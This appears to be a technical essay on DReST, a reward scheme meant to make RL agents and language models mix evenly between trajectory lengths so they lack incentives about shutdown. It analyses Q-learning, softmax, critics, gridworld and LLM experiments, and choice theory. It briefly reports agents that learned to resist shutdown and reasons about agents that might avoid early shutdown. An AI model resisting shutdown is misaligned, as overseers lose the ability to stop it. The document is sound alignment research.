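| 7 | 0.974 | 0.987 | short | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.974 | 0.944 | long | 1.171 |
| 9 | 1.073 | 0.944 | long | 1.111 |
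| 10 | 1.092 | 0.944 | long | 1.054 |

The learner repeats one trajectory length until the falling reward lowers its value estimate for that length below its estimate for the other, and then it switches. Over ten runs, it chooses the long trajectory five times and the short one five times. NEUTRALITY calculated from the training log would be 1, the maximum score.

Yet the learner never has a mixed policy. A copy frozen after run 5 would choose the short run every time, and a copy frozen after run 10, when the estimates are 1.073 and 0.944, would choose the long run every time. Each copy has a NEUTRALITY of 0. By the designers' behavioural definition, each has a preference, which depends on when training stopped.

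The learner's total reward is 10.30, slightly more than the 10.06 that a fair-coin agent would expect over ten runs. It can do better than the fair-coin agent because its estimates reflect which lengths it has used recently. An agent that learns during a meta-episode can therefore keep a rough record of the hidden count in its own parameters. The language models could in principle do the same, because they update several times per meta-episode, although each update is far smaller.

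If Q-learning continues, the streaks grow longer, lasting 2, 5, 7 and then 9 runs. The estimate for the unused length stays at the low value it had when the learner switched away from it, so the estimate for the current length has to fall further before the learner switches again. After 32 runs, 18 have been long and 14 short.

DReST suits A2C but not standard Q-learning, and an earlier approach to shutdown had the opposite problem. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed interrupting agents during training and using algorithms, such as Q-learning, that would not learn to avoid the interruptions. Thornley and colleagues recount a 2017 gridworld test of this idea by Jan Leike and colleagues, in which Rainbow, a value-based agent, allowed shutdown, while an A2C agent learned to resist it.

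### Sampling from the estimates instead

One remedy is to keep the value estimates but choose actions at random, favoring those with higher estimates. The usual method is softmax, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a temperature. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when τ is low and chooses almost uniformly when τ is high.

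Thornley and colleagues considered softmax and rejected it in a footnote. A DReST agent should mix between lengths but never choose a worse coin within a length. They argue that softmax will always give a bad action a non-negligible probability, because accurate estimates of a good and a bad action differ by only a finite amount. This objection concerns USEFULNESS and does not rule out softmax mixing evenly between the best long run and the best short run, whose values are equal.

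Whether the bad action's probability is negligible depends on the temperature. In the gridworld with the button, the best long run and the best short run are each worth 1, and pressing the button only to collect the smaller coin is worth 0.5. At τ = 1, softmax chooses this worse run 23 per cent of the time, so the objection holds. The probability falls to 0.3 per cent at τ = 0.1 and to about 2 in 100,000 at τ = 0.05, while the two best runs remain equally likely.

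Smaller differences in value are harder for a softmax agent to act on. With a time discount of 0.95, a wasted step that delays a coin reduces the coin's value by 5 per cent. An agent at τ = 0.1 that could go straight to the coin would still waste the step 38 per cent of the time. Lowering τ to 0.01 cuts this to under 1 per cent, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the estimates. If the agent overestimates one of two equally valuable lengths by 0.01, it chooses that length 73 per cent of the time, and an error of 0.05 raises this to more than 99 per cent. Softmax therefore needs a temperature well below the smallest difference in value that matters within a length, and well above the typical error between lengths.

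DReST helps keep those errors small. If an agent overestimates long runs, it picks them too often, which lowers their reward and then the estimate. The same correction acts on REINFORCE. It works best when the agent changes its estimates slowly enough to average over many rewards. With the large steps in the Q-learning example, the final gap between the estimates is 0.129, so a frozen copy that used softmax at τ = 0.1 would choose long runs about 78 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.01 it would choose them practically every time, as the greedy copy does. The correction also doesn't apply in gridworlds that the agent never trained on, so errors in its estimates there directly skew how often it chooses each length.

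With small steps, a softmax agent responds to unequal coins much as a policy-gradient learner does. For x = 2, 64 runs and τ = 0.1, it settles at choosing long runs 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent under REINFORCE with confined credit. Without the repeat discount, the same agent would choose long runs more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The mixture therefore comes almost entirely from the reward, although softmax is what allows the agent to mix its choices.

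In entropy-regularised Q-learning, or soft Q-learning, the agent maximises its reward plus τ times the entropy of its action choices. The optimal policy is exactly a softmax over values that include the entropy bonuses from later moves. In gridworlds, these bonuses also make the agent favour outcomes that it can reach by many routes.

Suppose three equally good routes lead to the coin that ends a long run, and only one leads to the coin that ends a short run. With equal rewards, no time discount and no repeat discount, soft Q-learning would choose a long run 75 per cent of the time. Adding the repeat discount at λ = 0.9, with 32 runs and τ = 0.1, lowers this to about 53 per cent if the agent learns slowly.

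Rewarding entropy only in the choice of length would avoid the side effect and the problem of inferior coins. Cullen and colleagues mention a similar method, directly maximising a weighted sum of USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY, but they prefer DReST because calculating these scores requires a full model of how the policy and the environment interact, which is practical in a small gridworld but not in larger settings.

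So the footnote's conclusion is too strong. Standard Q-learning cannot learn the policy that DReST aims for, but a softmax version with a suitable temperature, accurate estimates and small steps could come close. Policy-gradient methods are still the simpler choice, because they can drive the probability of a slightly worse action towards zero without also magnifying small errors between lengths.

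### What the critic estimates

PPO and A2C combine the two families, since they train a critic alongside the policy. They update the policy using the advantage, roughly the return the agent received minus the return the critic predicted. If a run earns a higher return than predicted, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its choices.

The critic receives the same observations as the policy, so the count is hidden from it too. Before the agent has chosen a length, the critic's best prediction is the average reward over all the counts that arise under the current policy. With λ = 0.9, 32 runs and no time discount, that average is about 1.02 for an agent that mixes lengths evenly and 0.50 for one that always picks the same length.

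Suppose the agent chooses long and short runs equally often overall, but has currently made two more long runs than short ones. Another long run would earn 0.90 and a short run 1.11. Plain REINFORCE would reinforce either choice, though it would reinforce the short run more strongly. With a critic that predicts 1.02, the long run's advantage is about −0.12 and the short run's about +0.09, so choosing the long run would make the agent less likely to choose it again.

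This makes learning less noisy but does not move the resting point. Subtracting the same prediction V from both rewards leaves the expected step at

p(1−p) · [(R_long − V) − (R_short − V)] = p(1−p) · (R_long − R_short).

Under these algorithms, the policy becomes stochastic because the overused length earns less. Thornley and colleagues give a different explanation. They write that the critic's estimates will be non-stationary, as the reward is, and that this will train the policy to be stochastic. But the expected step would be the same if the critic never changed its prediction. Once the agent's odds have settled, the average that the critic is trained to predict also stops changing, and the agent still varies its choice of length.

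A critic can influence the policy more directly if the algorithm uses its predictions in place of some actual rewards. A critic that lags behind the policy could then keep reinforcing a length after the agent has begun to overuse it. Cullen and colleagues' A2C agents used the full return within an episode, but their PPO agents replaced some rewards with predictions to a small extent. Cullen and colleagues collected 8,192 timesteps from each of three parallel gridworlds before each PPO update. At two or three timesteps per run, that covers roughly a hundred meta-episodes per gridworld, so the critic learns from an average over many counts, whereas the Q-learner followed the latest reward.

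PPO's entropy bonus, which resembles the one in soft Q-learning, probably does not explain the mixing. The A2C agents mixed with an entropy bonus of zero, and the default PPO agents did not mix even though their bonus was nearly as large as that of the DReST agents (0.015 against 0.02).

The critic also bears on account (c), which holds that training leaves the agent's value estimates unchanged and adds a rule to randomise on top of them. The critic's input omits the count but includes whether the agent has pressed the button, so the critic can form separate estimates for long and short runs. At the resting point the two lengths earn the same on average, so an accurate critic assigns them equal value, apart from the time discount. This holds even without the divisor m. If the long run's coin is then worth twice as much, the agent repeats long runs until both lengths earn an average of about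 1.47 per run over a meta-episode of 32. A critic trained from scratch on DReST rewards therefore has no earlier ranking to preserve, and it learns to value the two lengths almost equally.

A critic predicts discounted reward, but the policy network may still represent the larger coin as larger because it has to tell coins apart among trajectories of the same length. Language models trained with RLOO have no critic. RLOO compares a few answers with one another without training the model to predict their value, so it doesn't directly correct what the model had already learned about the value of longer trajectories.

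## What trained agents do in gridworlds and in text

The calculations for confined credit predict that an agent will choose long and short runs with equal probability when both earn the same, and will favour the length that earns more when they don't. Researchers have trained lookup tables, neural networks and language models with a reward that discounts repeated trajectory lengths. In the experiments below, outcomes are deterministic, so the agent's choice determines how long the run lasts and how much it can earn.

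### Lookup-table agents

Thornley and colleagues began with an agent that stores separate move probabilities for every observation. All four moves start equally likely, and REINFORCE adjusts their probabilities. In the main gridworld, a run lasts four timesteps, and pressing a button adds four more. The best short run collects a coin of value 2, and the best long run collects a coin of value 3. They trained ten agents on the DReST reward and ten on the ordinary coin reward, each for 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 runs, or 131,072 runs in total.

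| Reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| DReST | 0.9945 ± 0.0052 | 0.900 ± 0.011 |
| Default | 0.199 ± 0.043 | 0.936 ± 0.010 |

The default agents' NEUTRALITY of 0.199 means they chose the short run about 3 per cent of the time. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and went to the best coin whether or not they had pressed it.

DReST agents scored 0.036 lower on USEFULNESS than default agents, a gap more than three times the standard deviation among agents. Part of this gap is probably due to DReST agents getting less practice on each route. A default agent nearly always makes a long run, so its score depends almost entirely on one route, while a DReST agent has to learn two routes and gets about half as many attempts at each. Even so, DReST agents became USEFUL in about as many runs as default agents.

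The researchers repeated the comparison in eight more gridworlds, again with ten agents per reward. DReST agents came close to maximum NEUTRALITY in all eight and scored about as well as default agents on USEFULNESS. In one gridworld, the agent can reach a 3-coin only in a short run and a 1-coin only in a long one. Default agents consistently chose the short run, while DReST agents sometimes chose each, so DReST does not simply discourage long runs.

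In another gridworld, agents can collect coins of equal value in either a short or a long trajectory. Default agents still settled on the short one rather than mixing between the two, possibly because of the time discount. The ordinary reward does not push an agent back towards mixing once it starts to favour one length.

In a third gridworld, the choice of trajectory length comes at the last moment. DReST agents moved deterministically until then and randomised only where the routes divide.

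In one gridworld, neither kind of agent learned to reach a 3-coin far from the start. The divisor m included that coin, so long runs that ended at the nearer 2-coin earned less than the full reward. The DReST agents still kept a high NEUTRALITY, which suggests that training can tolerate some error in m.

### Coins of unequal value

Thornley and colleagues tested that tolerance in their experiment without the divisor, where one trajectory length offered a coin of value 1 and the other a coin of value x. They spaced the values of x evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100 and trained ten DReST agents and ten default agents on each value for 512 meta-episodes. All the agents learned to collect the coins, and their USEFULNESS approached 1.

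NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every x from 0.1 to 10, which agrees with the prediction for a learner with confined credit. This is a loose test, because an agent scores 0.5 when it chooses one length 89 per cent of the time, and the prediction at x = 10 is 84 per cent. Agents could have favoured one length somewhat more than predicted and still scored above 0.5.

A little over a quarter of the sampled values are above 27.6 or below 0.036, the thresholds beyond which mixing should stop. Real agents might stop mixing sooner because the rewards become so large. If x were 20, a long run after 63 short ones would earn about 550. At these agents' initial learning rate, a single update of that size could leave an agent choosing long runs almost every time.

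These results favour account (b), on which the reward sets the agent's odds. But each agent trained on only one value of x. Although the experiment shows that training on different coins produces different odds, it does not show whether an agent trained on one pair of coins would change its odds when offered another. Such a change would count against a preference gap.

### Neural networks in new gridworlds

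To test whether mixing generalises, Cullen and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 512 units each on 976 small gridworlds and tested it on 200 others. A lookup table would not work for this test because it has no entries for gridworlds outside its training set. The training gridworlds come from 34 basic designs. Reflections and rotations bring the number to 272, and the rest are copies of the smallest designs moved to different positions. None of the test gridworlds is a transformed copy of a training gridworld.

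The experiments used five agents for each algorithm and reward, each trained from a different random seed for 100 million timesteps. Each meta-episode had 32 runs, and λ was 0.9.

| Agent | NEUTRALITY, training | NEUTRALITY, test | USEFULNESS, training | USEFULNESS, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO default | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| PPO DReST | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.886 | 0.742 |
| A2C default | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.635 |
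| A2C DReST | 0.839 | 0.769 | 0.921 | 0.742 |

Most of the mixing carries over to new gridworlds. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes DReST agents in gridworlds as near-optimal on both scores. That is true of the lookup tables, but it overstates the performance of the networks, which collected about three-quarters of the available coin value in new gridworlds.

The NEUTRALITY scores are averages over gridworlds, so agents that behave very differently could get the same score. A PPO agent that chose between lengths with probabilities of about 21% and 79% in every gridworld would score 0.747. So would an agent that chose both lengths equally often in three-quarters of the gridworlds and always chose the same length in the rest. By the designers' behavioural definition, the first agent has no preferences between lengths in any gridworld, but the second has one in a quarter of them. The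 share of test gridworlds with NEUTRALITY near zero would be more informative than the average.

Even in the training gridworlds, the networks mixed less evenly than the lookup tables. One likely reason is that they also collected coins less reliably, and an agent that collects a smaller share of the available value at one length comes to favour the other. For example, if a network completes every short run but collects only half the available value in long runs, short runs earn it twice as much, even though m is exactly right. At these settings, a learner with confined credit would then choose short runs about 71 per cent of the time and score 0.87.

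### More gridworlds or more training

Cullen and colleagues also trained DReST agents on smaller sets of gridworlds for 20 million timesteps, keeping the other settings the same. Test scores rose steeply with the variety of the training set.

| Training gridworlds | PPO NEUTRALITY | PPO USEFULNESS | A2C NEUTRALITY | A2C USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.524 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.527 |
| 272 | 0.695 | 0.626 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
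| 976 | 0.805 | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.692 |

PPO agents trained on only 34 gridworlds scored 0.846 for NEUTRALITY in training and 0.524 in the test. They had learned to mix trajectory lengths in particular gridworlds, but had only partly learned to do so wherever two lengths are available. Adding reflected, rotated and shifted copies of the training gridworlds closed the whole gap at 20 million timesteps, even though the copies add no new designs.

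Longer training reopened the gap between PPO agents' NEUTRALITY in training and in test. After 20 million timesteps, PPO agents trained on all 976 gridworlds had almost identical scores, at 0.804 in training and 0.805 in test. After 100 million, in the main experiment, the training score was higher, at 0.845, and the test score lower, at 0.747. USEFULNESS rose from 0.771 to 0.886 in the training gridworlds but by only 0.003 in the test gridworlds. A2C agents improved on both test scores, though by less than in training.

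The PPO agents did not keep their NEUTRALITY in new gridworlds as training continued. An agent that had learned the rule "mix between lengths" in its general form should have kept it. This result is therefore relevant to the hope that POST will generalise well because it is a simple condition.

### Choosing λ and the number of runs

Both groups had to balance λ against the number of runs in a meta-episode. Thornley and colleagues trained eight lookup-table agents for each of 40 combinations, with λ from 0.5 to 0.99 and from 8 to 1,024 runs. High λ with few runs gave low NEUTRALITY, and low λ with many runs reduced USEFULNESS, even with rewards capped at 5.

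Cullen and colleagues found the same pattern with PPO, using λ from 0.5 to 0.99 and 4 to 64 runs. They ranked the combinations by 0.7 × USEFULNESS + 0.3 × NEUTRALITY in separate validation gridworlds. They gave NEUTRALITY less weight because the theory behind the method requires only that an agent's choice be clearly random, while a less USEFUL agent would struggle to compete with ordinary ones. Their networks' uneven odds are therefore partly a result of this weighting.

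Much of this trade-off comes from the threshold λ^(−(n−1)/2), the coin ratio at which agents stop mixing trajectory lengths. The repeat discount can also multiply a reward by up to this factor, which happens when an agent chooses one length in every run but the last and then switches. A designer who wants agents to keep mixing lengths when rewards are more unequal therefore has to accept larger possible rewards.

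| Setting | λ | Runs | λ^(−(n−1)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest incentive in the lookup-table trials | 0.99 | 8 | 1.04 |
| Neural networks | 0.9 | 32 | 5.1 |
| Main lookup-table experiment | 0.9 | 64 | 27.6 |
| April language model | 0.8 | 32 | 31.8 |

In the first row, a 4 per cent advantage for one length is enough to end the mixing. At the other extreme, λ = 0.5 with 64 runs gives a factor of about three billion. The researchers' settings give factors between about 5 and 32.

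### PPO's entropy bonus

Default PPO agents did not mix between trajectory lengths, even though their entropy bonus was nearly as large as that of the DReST agents. This is weak evidence that the bonus did not contribute to the DReST agents' mixing. Default agents earn the raw value of a coin, so in most gridworlds one length earns them at least a whole coin more than the other, and a bonus of 0.015 is far too small to matter against a difference of 1. DReST removes this difference by dividing by m, and a small bonus could have more influence when the two lengths earn almost the same.

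The A2C agents provide the cleaner test because they mixed without any entropy bonus. The size of the two effects also points to the repeat discount. At 32 runs and λ = 0.9, an agent that chooses long runs 70 per cent of the time earns on average about 0.69 less for a long run than for a short one. At the same odds, an entropy bonus of 0.02 pushes the agent towards an even split about as strongly as a reward difference of 0.017 would, roughly a fortieth of the effect of the repeat discount. PPO usually rescales its advantages, so the exact ratio will vary, but the bonus would remain the smaller influence. Both effects shrink closer to even odds, but the repeat discount remains much larger.

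### Why the networks scored higher on USEFULNESS

DReST agents collected a larger share of coins than default agents in the test gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The share was 11 per cent higher with PPO and about 17 per cent higher with A2C. DReST agents overtook default agents within the first 10 million timesteps. The researchers suggest that random choice reduces overfitting, as random exploration and noise in a network's parameters can. They note that the gap between training and test USEFULNESS is 49 per cent smaller under DReST for PPO and 35 per cent smaller for A2C.

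The PPO figures fit the explanation that DReST reduces overfitting. DReST agents did worse than default agents in training and better in the test, so the gap between their training and test performance was smaller. The A2C figures fit less well. DReST agents were slightly ahead in training too, at 0.921 against 0.911, so something besides reduced overfitting may have helped them.

One possible explanation for the advantage is that the USEFULNESS score counts an agent's performance only at the lengths it chooses. Suppose an agent in new gridworlds collects all the available value in short runs but only half in long runs. It scores 0.5 if it always chooses long runs and 0.75 if it mixes evenly, although it is no better at either length. Short runs involve fewer moves and are probably easier in an unfamiliar gridworld, and a default agent often goes for the button that lengthens the run. Separate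 USEFULNESS scores for long and short runs would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

Besides discounting repeated lengths, DReST divides each coin's value by m, so the best run earns about the same in every gridworld. Under the default reward, gridworlds with large coins produce larger updates and may dominate the network's training. Researchers could separate the two effects by training an agent on the divided reward without the repeat discount. If its test scores matched those of the DReST agents, randomness would not be the cause.

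The search for PPO settings also hints that not every kind of randomness improves generalisation. Cullen and colleagues tried entropy bonuses of 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, and chose the default agents' settings purely by USEFULNESS in the validation gridworlds. The chosen settings used the smallest bonus. If any kind of randomness helped, a larger bonus might have done better, although the range was narrow.

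DReST also did not prevent overfitting when there were few training gridworlds. PPO agents trained with DReST on 34 gridworlds scored 0.929 for USEFULNESS in training and 0.510 in the test. Randomness may still have helped, but there is little evidence that it did, and the USEFULNESS score and the divisor could each produce an advantage without it.

### A language model choosing between coins

In the April version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues described the gridworld in words to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and asked it to pick one of five options, listed in random order. Training questions used coins worth up to 25 and test questions used coins worth between 30 and 55, so no coin value appeared in both. They trained the model on 1,200 meta-episodes of 32 answers each.

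On 1,000 test questions, a DReST model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never chose any of the three worse options. A default model chose the best long run every time. Both kinds of model reached the maximum USEFULNESS of 1, but the DReST models took considerably longer.

The model mixed its choices on individual questions, with a moderate lean. The counts alone do not show this, because a model that always chose long on 436 of the questions and always short on the other 564 would produce the same totals. That model's NEUTRALITY would be 0, since the researchers calculated the score for each question before averaging. The actual score across five seeds was 0.966, which corresponds to odds of about 39/61 if they were the same on every question.

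### Language models choosing between office tasks

In one training prompt from the June version, the model chooses among four combinations of run length and quality. It can pick a run of 40,000 timesteps with a policy memo scoring 7 or 6 out of ten, or a run of 60,000 with a memo scoring 10 or 8. Cullen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 such prompts from 40 families of tasks, and tested them on 500 prompts from other families.

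| Model | Probability of long run, before | Probability of long run, after | NEUTRALITY, before | NEUTRALITY, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.789 | 0.502 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The average probabilities after training are close to one half, and the NEUTRALITY scores show that this is also true on individual prompts. Qwen's score of 0.998 means that its probabilities were typically within about three percentage points of one half. Llama's were typically within about two points.

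Both trained models had a USEFULNESS of 1.000 and put almost no probability on the weaker work. A high score is easier to get here than in a gridworld, since a memo rated 6 when 7 was possible still gets 0.86. Before training, Llama scored 0.944.

The language models came much closer to even odds between lengths on new tasks than the networks did in new gridworlds, but their task was much easier to generalise. A network has to find routes to the coins before it can randomise between them. A language model reads in the prompt what each option will lead to, and only has to name one, not carry it out. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to randomise a stated choice of length, but weaker evidence about agents whose run length depends on many small actions.

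The June comparison also lacks a model trained on the default reward, which the April one included. It compares DReST models only with models that had no fine-tuning, so it cannot separate the effect of the repeat discount from the effect of fine-tuning on this kind of prompt.

### Option order and sampled answers

In the sample policy-memo prompt, the best short run is option (a) and the best long run is option (c). If the training prompts all kept that order, a model could earn the full reward by splitting its probability between those two letters, without using any information about shutdown. It would also get perfect NEUTRALITY and USEFULNESS scores on any test with the same layout.

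Shuffling the options prevents this shortcut but can make a model seem to randomise when it doesn't. A model that always picks whichever good option comes first would choose long runs half the time over many shuffled prompts, even though it never randomises on any single prompt. A test has to shuffle the options and also check whether the model's choice varies when the order stays the same.

In October 2026 the group reported that option order had partly driven some of its earlier language-model results, and it replaced them with new experiments. It shuffled the options, had the models reason briefly before answering, and added a comparison with models fine-tuned on the default reward. Among the new models, gpt-oss-20b had the highest NEUTRALITY after DReST training, at 0.880, followed by Qwen3-14B at 0.798, Gemma 4 12B at 0.759 and Granite 4.2 8B at 0.648. No model trained on the default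 reward averaged more than 0.058. USEFULNESS was at least 0.990 throughout.

The measurement method also changed, so the new scores are hard to compare with the old ones. In June, the researchers read the probabilities that a model assigned to the option labels. This has no sampling error, but it captures only the model's immediate answer. When a model reasons first, much of the randomness may come from the reasoning, and the answer may be nearly fixed by the time the model names an option. For the new scores, the researchers therefore sampled eight complete answers to each prompt.

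Small samples make a random choice look less even than it is. A fair coin tossed eight times has an average entropy of about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b's score of 0.880 is close to what random choice would produce. The other three models scored clearly lower. Their scores could reflect a mild preference on every prompt or near-certain choices on some prompts, and the same ambiguity applies to the networks' averages.

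To check for order effects, the researchers scored how evenly each model mixed its choices across four answers given in one option order, and across four answers split between two orders. A model that responded only to position would score near zero on the first measure, but every model's first score was at most 0.06 below its second. Individual DReST models scored between 0.36 and 0.78 on the first measure, and a fair coin would average 0.78 over four tosses. Option order therefore doesn't explain most of the mixing, though some models' choices were far from evenly mixed.

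All these scores depend on sampling answers from the model's probabilities. Software can instead take the most probable answer every time. Qwen3-8B, which averaged 0.487 in the June test, would then make a fixed choice on every prompt, and the prompts where its odds were 49/51 would count as showing a preference for the short run. Whether the model lacks a preference in the designers' sense therefore depends partly on how a developer runs it.

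## Preference gap, indifference, noise or mixed strategy

A customer who orders pistachio ice cream on some days and mint on others may have no view about which is better. She may also rate them exactly equal, prefer one but sometimes order the other on a whim, or vary her order on purpose. If the menu never changes, her orders are consistent with all four explanations. The same is true of an agent that chooses short and long runs equally often. Choice theory, which infers preferences from choices, distinguishes these explanations by changing the menu and checking whether the choices change too.

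### The sweetening test

Thornley and colleagues use the standard definitions. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It is indifferent between two options if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preference gap between them if it weakly prefers neither. A single choice can't distinguish indifference from a preference gap, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option.

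Indifference and a preference gap differ in how the agent responds when one option improves. A sweetening of an option is another option that the agent prefers to it, and a souring is one that the agent likes less. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer any sweetening of one to the other, while an agent with a preference gap will still have no preference after at least some sweetenings.

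Write Long-2 for a long run that collects a coin of value 2, and name other runs in the same way. Suppose an agent makes these choices:

- It mixes between Short-1 and Long-1.
- It always takes Long-2 over Long-1.
- It still mixes between Short-1 and Long-2.

If the agent were indifferent between Short-1 and Long-1, it would rank Long-2 above both and choose it every time. It mixes instead, so its choices do not fit indifference. Thornley and colleagues point out that every agent satisfying POST must produce trios like this one, because it has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, so its preferences must be incomplete.

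Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, gives a version of the test that doesn't depend on the odds of the agent picking each option. If the set of options the agent is willing to pick stays the same when one of them improves, the agent has a preference gap between them. A shift from 50/50 to 60/40 would not count against a gap here, because the agent is still willing to pick either option.

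### One agent or several

Thornley and colleagues found all three choices in their lookup-table agents, but not in the same agent. In a gridworld called Around the Corner, agents consistently chose Long-2 over Long-1 and mixed between Long-2 and Short-1. In another, One Coin Only, agents mixed between Long-1 and Short-1. The researchers acknowledge that they trained separate agents for each gridworld. One agent could therefore be indifferent between Short-1 and Long-1, and another between Short-1 and Long-2. The researchers expected a single agent trained in both gridworlds to make all three choices.

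A single lookup table would not have been a good test of insensitivity to sweetening, because these agents observe whether a coin is still there but not what it is worth. If someone replaced a 1-coin with a 2-coin after training, the agent could not detect the change, so it would choose exactly as before and pass the test trivially.

The neural networks of Cullen and colleagues do observe coin values, and each was trained on hundreds of gridworlds, so they provide part of the missing evidence. Their test NEUTRALITY of about 0.75 shows that a single network mixes between trajectory lengths in many gridworlds with different coins. But the published scores are averages over gridworlds and do not show how the odds of choosing each length vary with the coins. The networks also collected only about three-quarters of the available value in new gridworlds, so it is less certain that they would always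 take Long-2 over Long-1.

The April language model comes closer. Its 1,000 test questions drew on 315 possible pairs of coins, so a complete trio of questions is easy to assemble. For example, one trio uses the pairs 30 and 40, 30 and 50, and 40 and 50, where the larger coin always requires pressing the button. The first two questions offer Short-30 against Long-40 and Short-30 against Long-50, and the third includes both Long-40 and Long-50. The model made all three kinds of choice. It never chose the smaller coin in a long run on any question, and its average NEUTRALITY of 0.966 allows fixed choices on at most 3.4 per cent of questions, so it must have mixed on nearly all of them.

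Its choices may still have depended little on the size of the coins. Each question states which coin the agent can reach with the button and which without it, and the two good options repeat those statements. A model could learn to pick at random between the options that match the description. The June prompts have a similar weakness. In the sample that Cullen and colleagues print, the options offer a "stronger" or a "weaker" result, and the scores appear only in the text above. A model could avoid the weaker result without reading the scores, and it would then not treat a rise in the long run's score from 8 to 10 as an improvement.

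The June results at least show that the odds hardly move. Qwen3-8B's were typically within about three percentage points of even. A preference gap would allow much larger swings, so it doesn't explain such steady odds, but the reward could explain them.

### What division by m removes

If the designer replaces the 4-coin in the running example with a 5-coin, the divisor m for the long run rises from 4 to 5, so the best long run still earns a task reward of 1. The agent therefore never receives a signal that the long run has improved relative to the short one.

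A complete ranking, with no preference gaps, can therefore fit every choice in the trio. Suppose an agent ranks each run by the share it collects of what is available at its length. In One Coin Only, Short-1 and Long-1 both have a share of 1, so the agent is indifferent and may mix between them. In Around the Corner, Short-1 and Long-2 both have a share of 1 and Long-1 has a share of one half, so the agent mixes between Short-1 and Long-2 and never takes Long-1.

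The argument for a gap rules this out by assuming that Long-1 keeps its place in the ranking from one gridworld to the next. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists this assumption, menu-independence, among the assumptions of Thornley's earlier shutdown theorem. Menu-independence means that if an agent ranks X at least as high as Y on one menu, it does so on every menu that contains both. Ranking by shares violates this. Although that would be odd in a shopper, it is natural in an agent whose reward depended on the menu throughout training.

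Every choice described so far fits indifference between equal shares. This also matches what the learner experiences, since both lengths earn the same average reward once training settles. Indifference between coins of equal value does not fit the later agents, because it would end as soon as the coins differed. Training brings the agent to indifference between equal shares and corrects any departure from it, which answers the usual objection that indifference depends on an exact balance and is easily upset.

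*Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats the same behaviour as a drawback. It notes that neutral agents keep randomising even when the longer run offers far more coins than the shorter one, so the loss of performance has no upper limit. This is true of agents whose training reward divides by m. Without the divisor, agents favour the length with more coins and, according to the calculations for confined credit, stop mixing once it offers enough of them. Because the unlimited insensitivity comes at least partly from the designer's division by m, it is poor evidence for a preference gap that no improvement can close.

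### Noise over a complete ranking

Economists and psychologists have long studied people who give different answers to the same question, and the usual models do not involve gaps. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever total is higher. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the best-known rule in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). It gives each option a probability proportional to its value:

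Pr(X) = v(X) / [v(X) + v(Y)].

The softmax rule for value-based learners has the same form, with v equal to e^(Q/τ). Under either rule, the agent has a complete ranking and mostly follows it. Sweetening an option makes the agent more likely to choose it, but not certain to, so a noisy chooser could keep mixing between Short-1 and Long-2. To detect a noisy chooser, a test has to measure how far the odds move as well as whether the mixing continues.

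In the experiment where Thornley and colleagues left out the divisor, one length offered a coin of value 1 and the other a coin of value x. This seems the natural place to look for noise, since the odds should follow the ratio of the coins' values. The table compares the odds given by Luce's rule, with each option's value equal to its coin's, with the odds a learner with confined credit settles at after training with 64 runs and λ = 0.9.

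| Coin x | Share of x-runs, Luce | NEUTRALITY, Luce | Share of x-runs, confined credit | NEUTRALITY, confined credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under this form of Luce's rule, NEUTRALITY falls below 0.5 once x exceeds about 8, but the trained agents stayed above 0.5 up to x = 10. The mismatch is small, and it disappears if value grows as the coin to the power 0.7. The rule then gives shares of 0.62, 0.76 and 0.83 for coins of 2, 5 and 10, almost the same as those for confined credit. The two explanations differ clearly only for very large coins, where the learner stops mixing but Luce's rule still gives a mixture. The experiment also does not test how a single agent responds to different coins, which is what a random-utility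 model describes.

The April language model provides a much sharper test. In every question, two of the five options collect the smaller coin, one without pressing the button and the other after pressing it. A rule whose probabilities depend only on coin values has to choose these two options equally often, however much noise it contains. Over 1,000 questions, the DReST model chose the first option 564 times and never chose the second.

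Independent noise in each option's value therefore cannot explain the choices, unless the underlying ranking already takes length or shares into account. Transport economists found a similar problem with Luce's rule. If a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, the rule predicts that painting half the buses blue will lead the commuter to take buses two-thirds of the time, although the colour should make no difference. The usual fix is to let similar options share noise, so that the values of the two buses rise and fall together and the commuter still drives about half the time.

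The same repair works for DReST agents. Suppose that on each run the agent draws a complete ranking at random. Half the time it ranks every long run above every short one, and half the time it does the reverse. Among runs of the same length, it always ranks larger coins higher. This agent chooses each length half the time, even when the long run's coin gets larger, and never takes a smaller coin when a larger one is available at the same length. When the outcomes are certain, its choices can't be distinguished from those of an agent with a preference gap.

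Agents that use Thompson sampling, a standard method for exploring uncertain options, work roughly this way. They draw one guess about which option is best from their current beliefs, then act on it. Their choices vary, but each follows a definite ranking. The distinction could matter a great deal for shutdown, because an agent that ranks long trajectories first on half of its runs might, on those runs, give something up to avoid an early shutdown. Only choices involving risk would reveal this.

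### The absent-minded driver

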